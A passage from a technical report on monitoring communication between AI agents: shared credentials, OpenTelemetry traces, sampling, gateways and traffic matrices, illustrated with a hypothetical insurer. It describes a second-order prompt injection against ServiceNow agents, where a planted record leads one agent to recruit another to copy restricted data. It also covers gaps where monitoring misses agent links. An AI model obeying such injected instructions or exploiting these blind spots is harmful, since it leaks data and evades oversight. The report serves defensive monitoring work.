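The two agents have become one node. The link between them starts and ends at the same point, so it looks like a program calling itself, and an analyst may well filter it out. Worse, the log entries for a proper request to Fraud Check and a request that bypasses it are now identical. The insurer built Fraud Check so that no payment would go out without a score, but it can no longer tell from this log whether that rule is being followed.

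If k of n agents share a key, the graph has n − k + 1 distinguishable nodes and (n − k + 1)(n − k) possible links between them, instead of n(n − 1). The insurer's graph has 12 possible links instead of 20. For a company with 50 agents, ten of which share a key, the graph has 1,640 instead of 2,450.

The insurer can sometimes still tell Fraud Check and Payment apart by their network addresses. If the two agents run on different machines, it can match each request to the machine that sent it. This fails when both agents run in one program, or when a cloud platform keeps moving them between addresses.

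Borrowed user credentials distort the graph more. If a claims handler lets Policy Lookup sign in with the handler's own account, the log records the agent's call to Payment as the handler's. The graph then leaves out the agent and shows a link to Payment that the handler never used. NIST describes letting agents use a person's credentials as a common way to give them access, and warns that it undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. The handler could truthfully deny making the request, but someone who did make a request could also deny it and blame an agent.

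Agents can also pick up credentials while they work. NIST mentions agents that find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. It also warns about an MCP feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could ask for a password this way, although the MCP specification warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

Separate credentials leave another gap when one agent serves many people. If forty claims handlers use Policy Lookup and it signs in under its own name, the log identifies the agent but not the handler. Infosys notes that an agent can act for several principals (the people or systems whose authority it uses) within a single task. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats agents that act for multiple users as a separate use case.

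The usual remedy is to put both names in the credential. Policy Lookup sends its own credential and a token that represents the handler to the identity provider, which returns a new token that names both and carries only the rights the task needs. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* describes how Uber repeats this exchange at every step, which preserves the chain from the person to the tool. Okta adds that the system required an engineering organisation that most companies will never have. Okta is probably right about the effort, although it sells an alternative.

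Two names in the token still aren't enough if Policy Lookup combines questions from six handlers into one request. The token would have to list all six handlers, or Policy Lookup would have to send a separate request for each.

### Reading the permitted graph from settings

Once agents have separate identities, a company can work out much of its permitted graph without waiting for any traffic. For each ordered pair of agents, it checks whether the first can find the second, get messages to it and present a credential that the second will accept. If all three conditions hold, the link from the first to the second belongs in the permitted graph. A shared key makes the third condition true for every agent that holds it.

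Next Generation Access Control, one of the standards in NIST's concept paper, represents access policies as a graph of users, objects and attributes. An administrator could treat each agent as both a user and an object, and follow the paths from one agent to another.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, provides a good example of how much the settings can reveal. Its AI platform, Now Assist, lets agents call on one another even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. AppOmni, a security vendor, found that this depends on three settings, all of which allow it by default. The language model must support agent discovery, the two agents must be on the same team, and the agent receiving the work must be discoverable. So for agents a and b,

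a may recruit b if (the model supports discovery) and (team of a = team of b) and (b is discoverable).

Now Assist automatically puts agents deployed to the same chat channel in the same team, and marks agents as discoverable when someone publishes them. With these defaults, every agent on the channel can recruit every other. If the insurer deployed its five agents this way, its permitted graph would have all 20 possible links instead of the four its designers planned. AppOmni reports that users often don't realise that agents have been grouped, and that most administrators don't know about the background components that find agents and pass them tasks.

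AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello showed how an attacker could use these links through a *second-order prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a stored record and an agent later follows them while working for someone else. In the test, a user with few rights planted the instructions. When an administrator used a harmless agent that read the record, that agent got a more powerful one to copy information that the first user had no right to see. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

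The case also shows why attribution is difficult. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation. A log that recorded only whose rights were used for the copying would point to the administrator, who had asked for something else. To find the person responsible, an investigator would need to know which record the first agent had read and who wrote it.

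ServiceNow told AppOmni that these behaviours were intended, and updated its documentation to make them clearer. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (November 2025) quotes Costello as calling the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Both positions are reasonable, since agents that can find help are a selling point, but a customer who doesn't know about the links can't decide whether to allow them.

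This was a demonstration on agents that the researcher had set up, and AppOmni sells a product that detects such attacks. But ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour is intended, so the evidence is stronger than a vendor's claim alone. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the demonstration as risk research and not as an incident, but whether anyone has carried out the attack hardly matters for the permitted graph.

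AppOmni recommends having a person supervise powerful tools and splitting agents into teams that each do one job. The insurer could put Intake, Policy Lookup and Fraud Check in one team, and Payment and Reporting in another. That would reduce the links available through discovery from 20 to 8 (six in the first team and two in the second). Policy Lookup could no longer recruit Payment, but Fraud Check, which needs to, couldn't either. The insurer would have to build the handoff from Fraud Check to Payment as a fixed workflow, which would also leave a written record of it.

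### What NIST has settled so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has been working on agent identity since February 2026, when it published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The centre proposes to explore how to identify and authorise agents, link them to the users who delegate to them, log their actions and track the data that goes into them. It asked for comments on how existing standards could do this, and aims to produce a practice guide based on commercially available technology.

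*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session in November, reports that more than 600 formal responses came in. In its August blog post, NIST drew on these comments to argue that companies should start with the standards they already have. It also pointed to unfinished standards such as Transaction Tokens, which are meant to pass authorisation details along a chain of people and agents so that each delegation can narrow the rights of the next. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

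The practice guide doesn't exist yet. Galluzzo refers to a planned project to demonstrate the identification, authentication and authorisation of agents, but on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE is still asking for feedback on whether a demonstration is the right output. (The centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the comments in an online resource hub and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. Reid and colleagues also count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

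The project's first phase covers agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Its list of relevant standards includes MCP but not A2A. The proposed logging work would link an action to the agent that performed it, which would at least distinguish Fraud Check's actions from Payment's. The concept paper doesn't describe a record of which agent asked which other agent to act.

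## Tracing a task from agent to agent

Software engineers use *distributed tracing* to record which program called which. They developed it for websites where one click can set off calls among dozens of programs, each with its own log. A *trace* is the record of one request across all the programs involved, and a *span* is one timed step in it, such as a database query or a call to another program. Tracing can give agents' separate logs the shared identifier they lack, as long as every program along the way records the identifier and passes it on.

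### How separate programs build one trace

Suppose a claims handler submits claim 5521 to Intake. Intake's tracing library, the code that records its steps, generates a random identifier for the whole trace and another for Intake's own span. When Intake calls Fraud Check, the library puts both identifiers in a header of the request, called traceparent. W3C's *Trace Context*, the web standard for this header, gives an example:

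`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two characters give the format version. The next 32 identify the trace, and the 16 after that identify the span that made the call. The last two hold flags, including one showing whether the caller is recording the trace.

Fraud Check's library keeps the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own span and records the caller's span as the *parent*. When Fraud Check calls Payment, it sends a header containing the same trace identifier and its own span's identifier as the parent. Payment does the same when it calls Reporting.

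Each program sends its finished spans to a *collector*, a program that receives telemetry and passes it to storage. The spans arrive separately and often out of order. The storage system groups those with the same trace identifier and places each span under its parent, which produces a tree with Intake at the top. Reporting received only the identifier of the span that called it, but an analyst can follow the parents from Reporting through Payment and Fraud Check to Intake.

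### Finding the links in the tree

The tree also contains model calls, tool calls and database queries, so someone still has to pick out the links between agents. They can start at each span that invokes an agent, follow its parents up the tree to the first span that belongs to another agent, and draw a link from that agent to the invoked one.

Here is a simplified trace from the day Policy Lookup asks Payment for a transfer, using the tool called "send_transfer":

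| Span | Parent | Step | Agent | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Run agent | Intake | None |
| 2 | 1 | Run agent | Policy Lookup | Intake to Policy Lookup |
| 3 | 2 | Call model | Policy Lookup | None |
| 4 | 2 | Call "send_transfer" | Policy Lookup | None |
| 5 | 4 | Run agent | Payment | Policy Lookup to Payment |
| 6 | 5 | Run agent | Reporting | Payment to Reporting |

Span 5 is the most useful because the trace shows an agent running underneath Policy Lookup's tool call, whereas a log of MCP calls would show only that Policy Lookup used a tool. The trace also shows a payment with no Fraud Check anywhere above it.

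Tracing a task through a tool call requires the tool's server to join the caller's trace, which hasn't always happened. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article from the database vendor Greptime, describes agents and MCP servers producing two unconnected traces for the same call. When both sides pass on the trace context, the server's span appears under the client's in a single trace.

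A remote call can produce two spans that name Payment, one from the caller's library and one from Payment's own. The rule specifies *another* agent so that the analyst doesn't draw a link from Payment to itself. Both spans then lead back to the same sender, and the analyst must count them as one call.

The same condition causes an error when an agent starts a copy of itself. Suppose Fraud Check calls copy 1 of Payment, which starts copy 2 to handle a large batch. If both spans are labelled only "Payment", the rule skips copy 1 and records a second call from Fraud Check, which made only one. The spans need instance identifiers to prevent this.

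A trace can also miss how information moves between agents, because it records the calls between them. If Intake gets a score from Fraud Check and copies it into a request to Payment, the tree shows Intake calling both. It shows no link from Fraud Check to Payment, even though Payment received Fraud Check's score.

### What the agent conventions specify

To apply the rule automatically, a program must identify the spans that invoke an agent. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains shared formats and tools for telemetry, including *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names for what programs record. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an operation called invoke_agent, with fields for the agent's name, identifier, version and conversation. In the insurer's trace, span 5 would be named "invoke_agent Payment".

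The conventions label remote calls CLIENT and may label calls inside one process INTERNAL. Recording calls inside a process is an advantage of tracing, because network monitoring can miss them. A library inside Eon's main service, for example, could record the function calls between agents there.

The identifier is less dependable. OpenTelemetry requires gen_ai.agent.id only "if applicable", and the agent's name only when it is available, so a developer can follow the conventions and still produce a span labelled "invoke_agent" that doesn't identify the agent. OpenTelemetry's example identifier also begins with "asst_" and looks like the identifier of a saved assistant, so all ten copies of Payment would presumably share one identifier.

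The span has a field for the invoked agent but none for the caller. The caller can be identified only from the tree, so a break in the tree can remove it from the record. The conventions also leave out the instruction that authorised the call. They cover message text, but only as an option that someone has to switch on. Greptime adds that a company can store the text separately and put only a reference in the span, so that different people can have access to each.

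*Azure AI Foundry* (paulshealy, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, announced several additions to OpenTelemetry that the company had developed with Outshift, Cisco's incubation unit. One was a span called agent_to_agent_interaction, which would sit under invoke_agent and trace communication between agents. An analyst could then search for these spans instead of inferring every link from the tree of spans.

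The post links to changes that OpenTelemetry had already merged, but this span doesn't seem to have been among them. It isn't in the list of operations in OpenTelemetry's agent conventions, or in the examples in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a later summary from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry. Those examples include a planning operation that resembles another of Microsoft's proposals. Microsoft says it has built the additions into its own products and into packages for LangChain, LangGraph and OpenAI's agent software. A company that uses those packages may therefore have some agents that produce a type of record its other agents don't.

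### Traces in A2A and Kubernetes

A2A has an optional extension for traceability, which an agent declares in its agent card. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension's main component, a structured log called a ResponseTrace. Each step in the log is a call either to a tool or to another agent of any type. If that agent also supports the extension, its steps can be included in the first agent's log.

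This relaxes A2A's principle that a remote agent is opaque to its caller, but only for agents that opt in. If Fraud Check supports the extension and Payment doesn't, the extension could show Intake that Fraud Check called Payment, but not that Payment then called Reporting. The log might still record a call to Payment through "send_transfer" as an ordinary tool call.

Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* is a proposal for Kubernetes, software that runs and connects programs across many machines, and it focuses on gateways. It combines the traceparent header with *baggage*, a standard way to send extra named values with a request. The proposed values are agent.id, for the agent carrying out the operation, and user.id, for the person who delegated authority to it. A gateway can read both from the request without waiting for anyone to assemble the tree.

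In the proposal's worked example, an agent tries to call a tool that deletes a customer's data. Its request carries the identifiers of the trace and of the span for the tool call. The gateway opens its own span under that one, finds no rule that allows the deletion, and refuses. The trace then records the attempt, the refusal and the default rule that led to it. An insurer that blocked calls from Policy Lookup to Payment would probably want the same record, because repeated refusals mean that something keeps attempting the blocked call.

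Baggage is limited as evidence because it is plain text that any program on the route can change, and nothing in the header proves who wrote it. Each agent also has to replace agent.id with its own name before calling the next. If Payment passed on the value it had received, Reporting would record Fraud Check as its caller. The user's identifier would distinguish a claims handler's order from a finance manager's, but two orders from the same handler would look alike unless the baggage also included an identifier for the order.

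### Draft conventions and rival names

OpenTelemetry started its generative AI working group in April 2024. Greptime's history of the generative AI conventions shows changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. OpenTelemetry (2026) opened a separate repository for these conventions on 5 May 2026, and the repository had 123 open issues by 22 May. OpenTelemetry completed the move in June with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and its notice on the old page, *Moved*, links to the new location.

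The conventions still had the status "Development" after the move, so names and structures can change. Wang found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* also reports that every convention for generative AI remained in Development, and recommends OpenTelemetry for trial use. Even a stable release couldn't ensure that a system is observable from end to end, since the conventions only specify what to call things, and someone still has to write the code that records them. Some websites make the conventions sound more finished than they are. Business Tech Navigator, for example, describes them as a release that ensures "end-to-end observability".

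One company can easily have several versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions running at once. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software followed version 1.36 or earlier not to change its default output, so customers get the new names only if they change a setting. The Kubernetes proposal tells developers to follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, but its own examples still use a field called gen_ai.system, which version 1.37 had replaced.

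Other tools use different names altogether. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Datadog, sorts tracing tools by how closely they follow the conventions. The ranking is openly personal, and Datadog sells a product that reads this telemetry, but the faults it lists are specific enough for anyone to check:

- Adapters from OpenInference and Langfuse removed OpenTelemetry's field names and substituted their own.
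- Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including numbers.
- OpenLIT recorded tool calls as details of the parent span instead of giving each its own span.
- Some add-on libraries recorded steps that the agent framework was already recording, which produced duplicates.

Each of these can distort a communication graph. If the insurer searches for gen_ai.agent.name and Fraud Check's tool writes the name under another label, the search returns nothing for Fraud Check. Groves warns that mismatches like this produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message, so an analyst could easily conclude that Fraud Check had been idle. Missing tool spans remove steps that the rule has to follow, and duplicates make a link look busier than it is.

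The differences are shrinking. Groves found that several frameworks, including Microsoft's Agent Framework, AWS Strands and Pydantic AI, now produce traces in close to the current format without an add-on. A post on Dynatrace Community reports that Arize, the company behind OpenInference, donated it to OpenTelemetry in June. For now, the Kubernetes proposal recommends translating other names into OpenTelemetry's at the collector. That works for known differences, but many companies write their own tracing code, and Groves has seen such code record token counts under invented names. The insurer should therefore inspect a few raw spans from each agent before trusting a graph built from them.

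### Where the chain breaks

Suppose Payment calls Reporting through an old library that the tracing software doesn't cover. Payment sends the request without a traceparent header and records no span for it. Reporting receives an ordinary request and starts a new trace. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* explains that Dapr, which handles calls between programs, normally creates a trace identifier when a request arrives without one.

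The collector now holds two valid traces, neither of which contains an error. One begins with Intake and ends with Payment, and the other begins with Reporting, which appears to have started on its own. If Payment had recorded its outgoing call, the insurer could still link Payment to Reporting, but it couldn't connect Reporting's later steps to claim 5521.

Matching the two traces by time is possible but unreliable. If the insurer makes 600 payments an hour and Reporting starts within 30 seconds of each, an average of five payments fall within the window for each report. A claim number in both traces would identify the right payment. The insurer can also search for traces that begin with Reporting. Nobody starts Reporting by hand, so such a trace is a sign that a header went missing.

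An agent that records nothing can cause a false link in the graph, which is worse than a gap. Suppose the insurer bought Fraud Check as a finished product that emits no spans but forwards the traceparent header unchanged. Intake's library records the call to Fraud Check as an ordinary web request, with no agent's name. Payment's span then has that web request as its parent, so the rule follows the parent spans up to Intake and draws a link from Intake to Payment. Fraud Check ran, but the graph looks the same as it would if Intake had skipped the check.

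A working IBM system illustrates the problem of separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that help engineers monitor computer systems. An orchestrator receives a question and sends tasks over A2A to agents that prepare data, write queries, draw charts and manage stored traces. The paper lists five of the six agents as loading a tracing library built on OpenTelemetry when they start. The list leaves out the agent that generates data schemas.

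Each of the five agents writes its model calls and tool calls to its own log, so an engineer following one request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. In the paper's main example, a question about costs passes through all six agents. The engineer would have to join five logs, and the sixth agent has no log of this kind. The system was built for monitoring by people who know the subject, but it lacks a joined record of its own agents' requests. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A would let an engineer follow a request directly.

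Traces also often break at sub-agents in coding tools, because one program may start another on the same machine without sending it a web request. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) gives the example of a workflow runner that starts a shell, which launches a build tool, which starts several test processes. No header carries the identifiers between these programs, so the spans can end up in separate traces. The proposed solution puts the trace context in an *environment variable*, a named value that a program can pass to the programs it starts. In September, OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to make this method stable.

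Tracing agents that run on a supplier's platform depends on what data the supplier makes available. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets customers send traces from its Claude platform, including Claude Managed Agents, to their own monitoring tools. If the insurer ran Fraud Check there, it could collect Fraud Check's spans, but they would join the trace for claim 5521 only if they carried that trace's identifier.

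Tracing a company's own agents takes engineers' time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that someone must find places in each framework's code to attach the tracing, map the framework's operations to OpenTelemetry's conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

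That could make covering an unusual framework much less work. Groves cautions that language models tend to write tracing code in the older format, because most existing examples use it. OpenTelemetry's agents check their output with Weaver, a tool that compares telemetry with the conventions. This should catch many such mistakes, but not calls that the code never records. All these methods rely on software in or around the agents to report what they do, which is one reason to record traffic from outside as well.

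### What sampling removes

Storing every trace can be expensive, so companies often keep only a sample. Usually the first program decides at random whether to record a trace, and sets the flag at the end of the traceparent header to 01 for yes or 00 for no. Later programs follow that decision, so the system keeps either the whole trace or none of it.

If the system keeps a share p of traces, and a link occurs in k of them, the chance of seeing the link at least once is

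1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a sampling rate of 10 per cent, a link that occurs in only one trace has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. A link that occurs in five traces has about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5), and a link must occur in at least 29 traces for the chance to pass 95 per cent.

Sampling works well for measuring how long a typical claim takes, but it is bad for finding unplanned links, since many of these will be rare. The insurer would see the daily traffic from Intake to Fraud Check almost immediately but would probably miss Policy Lookup's single call to Payment.

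Much more is lost if the programs don't follow a common decision about which spans to keep. http.dev, a reference site for web developers, notes that programs further along the chain are free to override the flag. If Intake, Fraud Check, Payment and Reporting each keep 10 per cent of their spans independently, only one chain in 10,000 keeps all four spans. About 34 per cent of chains keep at least one, so the storage fills with fragments whose parent spans are missing. If drawing a link requires a span from both programs, only 1 per cent of calls provide the pair. A link that occurs five times then has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 41 per cent when the programs follow a common decision.

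The collector can instead wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. The insurer could keep every trace that contains a link outside its design, plus a tenth of the rest. It would still have to send every span to the collector and hold it there until the decision. The waiting time is hard to choose because an agent's task may pause overnight for a person's approval. The conversation in *Agents of Chaos* lasted at least nine days, which is longer than any sensible limit.

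### What takes up the space

Greptime's sample trace suggests that text takes up most of the storage. An agent answers a question about an order with two model calls and one tool call, which produce five spans. The model calls use 4,662 tokens in total, or roughly 19 kilobytes of text at four characters a token. If each span needs about one kilobyte for its other fields, the trace takes up about 5 kilobytes without the text and 24 with it.

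On these assumptions, leaving out the text saves about 79 per cent of the space and keeps every link. Keeping only a tenth of the traces saves 90 per cent but hides most rare links. A company that mainly wants to know which agents communicate should therefore drop the text before it drops any traces. Without the text, it can't check whether an instruction changed on the way, so it could keep the text for a few sensitive links, such as those into Payment.

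IBM's system includes an agent that manages this trade-off. It can start when a monitoring tool raises an alert that telemetry is driving up cloud costs, or when an engineer asks it to save money. It then compares sampling methods, recommends one and applies it. Siddharth and colleagues tested the agent on 30 constructed scenarios with simulated cost data, and it got 22 completely right. In the nine cases where it applied a policy, it chose the best sampling method five times. Most failures came from calling the wrong tools, and in one case it first tried to evaluate a sampling rate of zero.

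Nine cases are too few to establish how good the agent is, but they are a reason to keep having it ask a person before changing anything, since a poor choice here permanently removes evidence. The simulated tools also fixed in advance which method was best at each sampling rate, so the test didn't measure whether the agent's policies would keep the only trace of an unplanned link.

A company can also count the calls between each pair of agents before it samples traces. The collector adds one to the pair's counter when a call arrives, then keeps or discards the trace as usual. Fifty agents have 2,450 possible links, so hourly totals come to at most 58,800 numbers a day, however many calls the agents make. The insurer would have a count of one for Policy Lookup to Payment even if it had discarded the trace. It could then set the collector to keep every later trace that includes that pair.

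## Watching gateways and network traffic

A collector can count only the calls that programs report to it. A *gateway*, a program that passes calls between agents and whatever they call, keeps its own record, so it can log a request from Policy Lookup to Payment even if neither agent has tracing software. Kovrr notes that a gateway needs no changes to the agents' code but misses anything that doesn't pass through it.

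### What a gateway does with a call

Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes how one commercial gateway handles an outgoing call. Suppose Policy Lookup sends a request to Payment. The gateway intercepts it and identifies the sender by the SPIFFE name that Google's platform gives each agent. It then checks that an access rule lets this sender reach this destination, and looks up the destination in a registry of approved agents and tools. Optional filters search the content for leaked data or hidden instructions. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it to Payment. The gateway also exports a record of the call to Google's logging and tracing services.

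The gateway blocks any call that no rule allows, so its rules describe a permitted graph of the agents and its log provides an observed one. If the insurer had written rules for only its four planned links, the gateway would block Policy Lookup's request and log the refusal. If someone had instead written a single rule to save time, letting every agent reach Payment, the request would go through like any other.

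The gateway can read encrypted messages because Policy Lookup's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to Payment. How much it reads depends on the protocol. Google's gateway can extract details such as the tool's name from MCP messages, but it doesn't parse A2A messages. Its log of an A2A call should therefore include the names of the two agents, but probably not the task number inside the message.

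MuleSoft sells a gateway that does more with A2A. It can log or block sensitive information in messages, and it replaces the web addresses in agent cards with its own. An agent that reads Payment's card therefore finds the gateway's address, which presumably keeps callers from going around the gateway. The open-source agentgateway, according to its *Introduction*, carries A2A, MCP, calls to language models and ordinary API traffic through one program. This puts calls to agents and calls to tools in the same log, although someone still has to note that "send_transfer" leads to an agent.

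A gateway can also refuse a message because of its content. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking's proposal, a gateway blocks an email because it contains a social security number and a credit card number, and records the types of data and the field they were in. Because a refused agent may try again with different arguments or another tool, the proposal would give all the attempts one trace identifier. The insurer could then see that two refused requests from Policy Lookup were attempts at the same transfer.

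A gateway's log can still be wrong about a call it handled. Guan (2026) looked in agentgateway for cases where the gateway interprets an operation differently from what the receiving service gets. Guan lists translating between protocols, inspecting the message body and reusing sessions as possible causes. For example, a gateway might log the tool name in a header while the server acts on a different name in the body, unless one of them checks that the two match.

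A bigger problem is that Google's gateway covers only agents on two of Google's own platforms, and on one of them it handles only outgoing calls. If Policy Lookup ran somewhere else and called Payment on Google's platform, the registry and access rules wouldn't apply, because Google uses them only for outgoing calls. The gateway would have to rely on whatever identity Policy Lookup passed, which could be a claims handler's.

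The insurer can prevent some bypasses with a firewall that lets Payment accept connections only from the gateway. A direct request from Policy Lookup would then fail, and the firewall could log the attempt. This works only if the two agents communicate over a network that the insurer controls.

### Counting messages in a matrix

A gateway's log has at least one entry for every call, which is too many for a person to read. A *traffic matrix* condenses them into a table with a row for each sender, a column for each receiver and a count in each cell. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, propose a version for agents that also counts failed messages. Tsoukatos is in the US Air Force, and all three work at MIT. Each entry is a complex number,

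A(i, j) = v + u√−1,

where v is the number of messages that agent i delivered to agent j, and u is the number that failed. An entry of 12 + 3√−1 means 12 delivered messages and 3 failures, or 15 attempts. The complex number is just a convenient way to keep two counts in one cell, because the software library they use for large, mostly empty matrices already supports it.

They keep two of these matrices. One records the original sender and final receiver of each message, and the other records every hop along the way. If agent 1 sends a message to agent 3 through agent 2, the first matrix has an entry for 1 to 3, while the second has entries for 1 to 2 and 2 to 3.

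Tsoukatos and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulation. An orchestrator in the corner of a grid has to map the grid using sub-agents, each of which can see only the three-by-three block of squares around it. The simulation can use a language model but doesn't need one, because in the basic version a simple rule sends the nearest free sub-agent to the nearest unknown square.

In the first scenario, every sub-agent can reach the orchestrator from anywhere. The two matrices are identical, and only the orchestrator's row and column contain messages. Any other entry would mean two sub-agents had contacted each other.

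The second scenario limits the range to 20 squares and lets sub-agents relay messages. The sender-and-receiver matrix keeps its shape, because all messages still start or end at the orchestrator. The hop matrix now has entries between sub-agents, which someone who had only that matrix could easily mistake for conversations between them.

The third scenario has unlimited range and a chain of command. The orchestrator directs two sub-agents, one of which directs two others while the second directs one. The matrices are again identical, but the entries follow the hierarchy. A message sent directly from the lowest-ranked sub-agent to the orchestrator would be normal in the first scenario and a breach in this one. The matrix would show the link in both cases, so an analyst has to know the design to tell whether it is a breach.

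The last scenario cuts the range to 5 squares. Many messages fail even with relays, and the imaginary parts record how many fail and between which agents. In a company, the imaginary parts could count calls that a gateway refused.

Tsoukatos and colleagues say that an anomaly can be easy to spot in the first scenario, which is true when the observer knows which cells should be empty. But they measured no detection rate, and none of the four scenarios includes a misbehaving agent. The hierarchy has only five sub-agents. Every message had to go through one function that imitated a network and logged each attempt. This function worked like a gateway that no agent could bypass, so the simulation can't show how many links the method would miss in a real company. They plan thousands of runs with thousands of sub-agents, artificial examples of abnormal traffic, and use in existing agent systems.

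They also suggest saving space by storing only the phase, the angle that expresses the ratio of failed to delivered messages. This would be a poor choice for finding unplanned links, because the angle is zero for any link with no failures, whether it delivered one message or a million.

### The undesigned link in the insurer's matrix

Suppose the insurer handles 400 claims in a day and approves 310 of them for payment. The matrix below counts requests but not replies, which would fill the opposite cell for every link. Where messages failed, the cell shows the delivered and failed counts as a pair.

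| From / to | Intake | Policy Lookup | Fraud Check | Payment | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0 | 400 | (400, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Policy Lookup | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Fraud Check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 310 | 0 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 311 |
| Reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four planned links take up four of the 20 off-diagonal cells, and the other 16 should be zero. Policy Lookup's request to Payment is the only 1 in its row. A program can find it by checking those 16 cells, however busy the planned links are. A company without a reliable design needs a way to score unusual links instead. If a gateway had refused the request, the cell would be (0, 1), which still differs from an empty cell.

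The table also shows that Payment received 311 requests and sent 311 reports, but Fraud Check approved only 310. An accountant might notice this difference without looking at the Policy Lookup cell.

The hop matrix would be less useful if all these calls went through a gateway. It would show Intake sending 800 successful requests to the gateway, Fraud Check 310, Payment 311 and Policy Lookup one, and the gateway sending 311 requests to Payment. Policy Lookup's entry would still look odd, because its design includes no outgoing requests. But if Fraud Check had secretly contacted Reporting, one extra request among 310 would be hard to notice. A network monitor records only these hops, so the insurer would need the gateway's log to identify the real senders and receivers.

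Neither matrix shows which claim led to the payment, because all 400 claims passed through Policy Lookup and the matrices have no times or task numbers.

### Working out chains from timing

Without a gateway or a trace, a network monitor can still identify which addresses exchange messages, even encrypted ones, but it has to infer from their timing which calls caused others.

*Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) presents two ways to find slow components in systems that companies had assembled from different vendors' software, often without having the source code.

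The first method infers which call caused another from how the calls nest. Suppose Intake calls Fraud Check at time 0 and gets its reply at 900 milliseconds. Fraud Check calls Payment at 200 milliseconds and gets its reply at 800. The second call falls within the first, so the first probably caused it.

Matching calls to requests gets harder when Fraud Check handles several claims at once. Suppose Intake's requests arrive at 0 and 30 milliseconds, and Fraud Check calls Payment at 100 and 130, before it has answered either request. Each call could belong to either request, so the method gives half a point to each of the four possible delays: 100, 70, 130 and 100. The 100-millisecond delay appears twice and gets one point in total, so the method matches the first call to the first request and the second to the second. Over thousands of calls, the usual delay stands out much more clearly.

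The second method works on messages that don't come in pairs of calls and replies. It turns the messages arriving at Fraud Check into a series s₁(t) and the messages leaving it into a series s₂(t), then slides one along the other and measures how well they match at each delay d:

C(d) = Σ s₁(t) s₂(t + d), summed over all times t.

If Fraud Check usually calls Payment two seconds after Intake calls Fraud Check, C, the cross-correlation of the two series of calls, has a spike at two seconds. Aguilera and colleagues typically required a spike to be about four standard deviations above the average.

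They tested this method on 81,044 records of emails passing between servers, for which they knew the true paths. Depending on the settings, between 21 and 29 per cent of the paths it reported were false. When they ignored paths with fewer than 100 messages, the false ones disappeared at every time setting except the coarsest. This filter works well for someone looking for a slow server, but it would also remove Policy Lookup's one call to Payment.

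Agents also make timing less informative. In tests, the nesting method generally produced more false paths when delays varied more or when more calls ran at once. A language model might take two seconds over one claim and two minutes over the next. As Dangol describes, an A2A call also returns immediately, and the updates arrive later. If Fraud Check acknowledges Intake's request after 50 milliseconds and calls Payment four seconds later, the second call starts after the first has ended. Aguilera and colleagues list this as a case their nesting method can't handle.

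The nesting method can still help when traffic is light. If Policy Lookup was handling only one claim, and hadn't yet replied to it, when it called Payment, that claim is the obvious cause of the call.

Researchers are still working on the problem for ordinary programs. *CrossTrace* (2025) matches steps across threads and services, and *Backstitch* (2026) tries to restore the links between requests and their causes across a company's production systems. Both are about microservices, the small programs that make up a large website.

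### Recognising agents in encrypted traffic

Timing and message size can also help identify an agent when its address doesn't. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. An agent that searches the web produces a burst of data, a pause and another burst, while one that draws a picture may pause for longer and then send a large file. The researchers divided the traffic into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a classifier on the results. It identified the right agent 86.7 per cent of the time.

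This was a favourable test, because Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main functions. An agent that answers a casual question without using its tools looks much like any other. Even 86.7 per cent accuracy would be too low to build a communication graph. If the insurer guessed the sender of each of its 1,422 successful requests with that accuracy, it would get about 189 wrong, and the resulting false links would make the real one from Policy Lookup hard to find.

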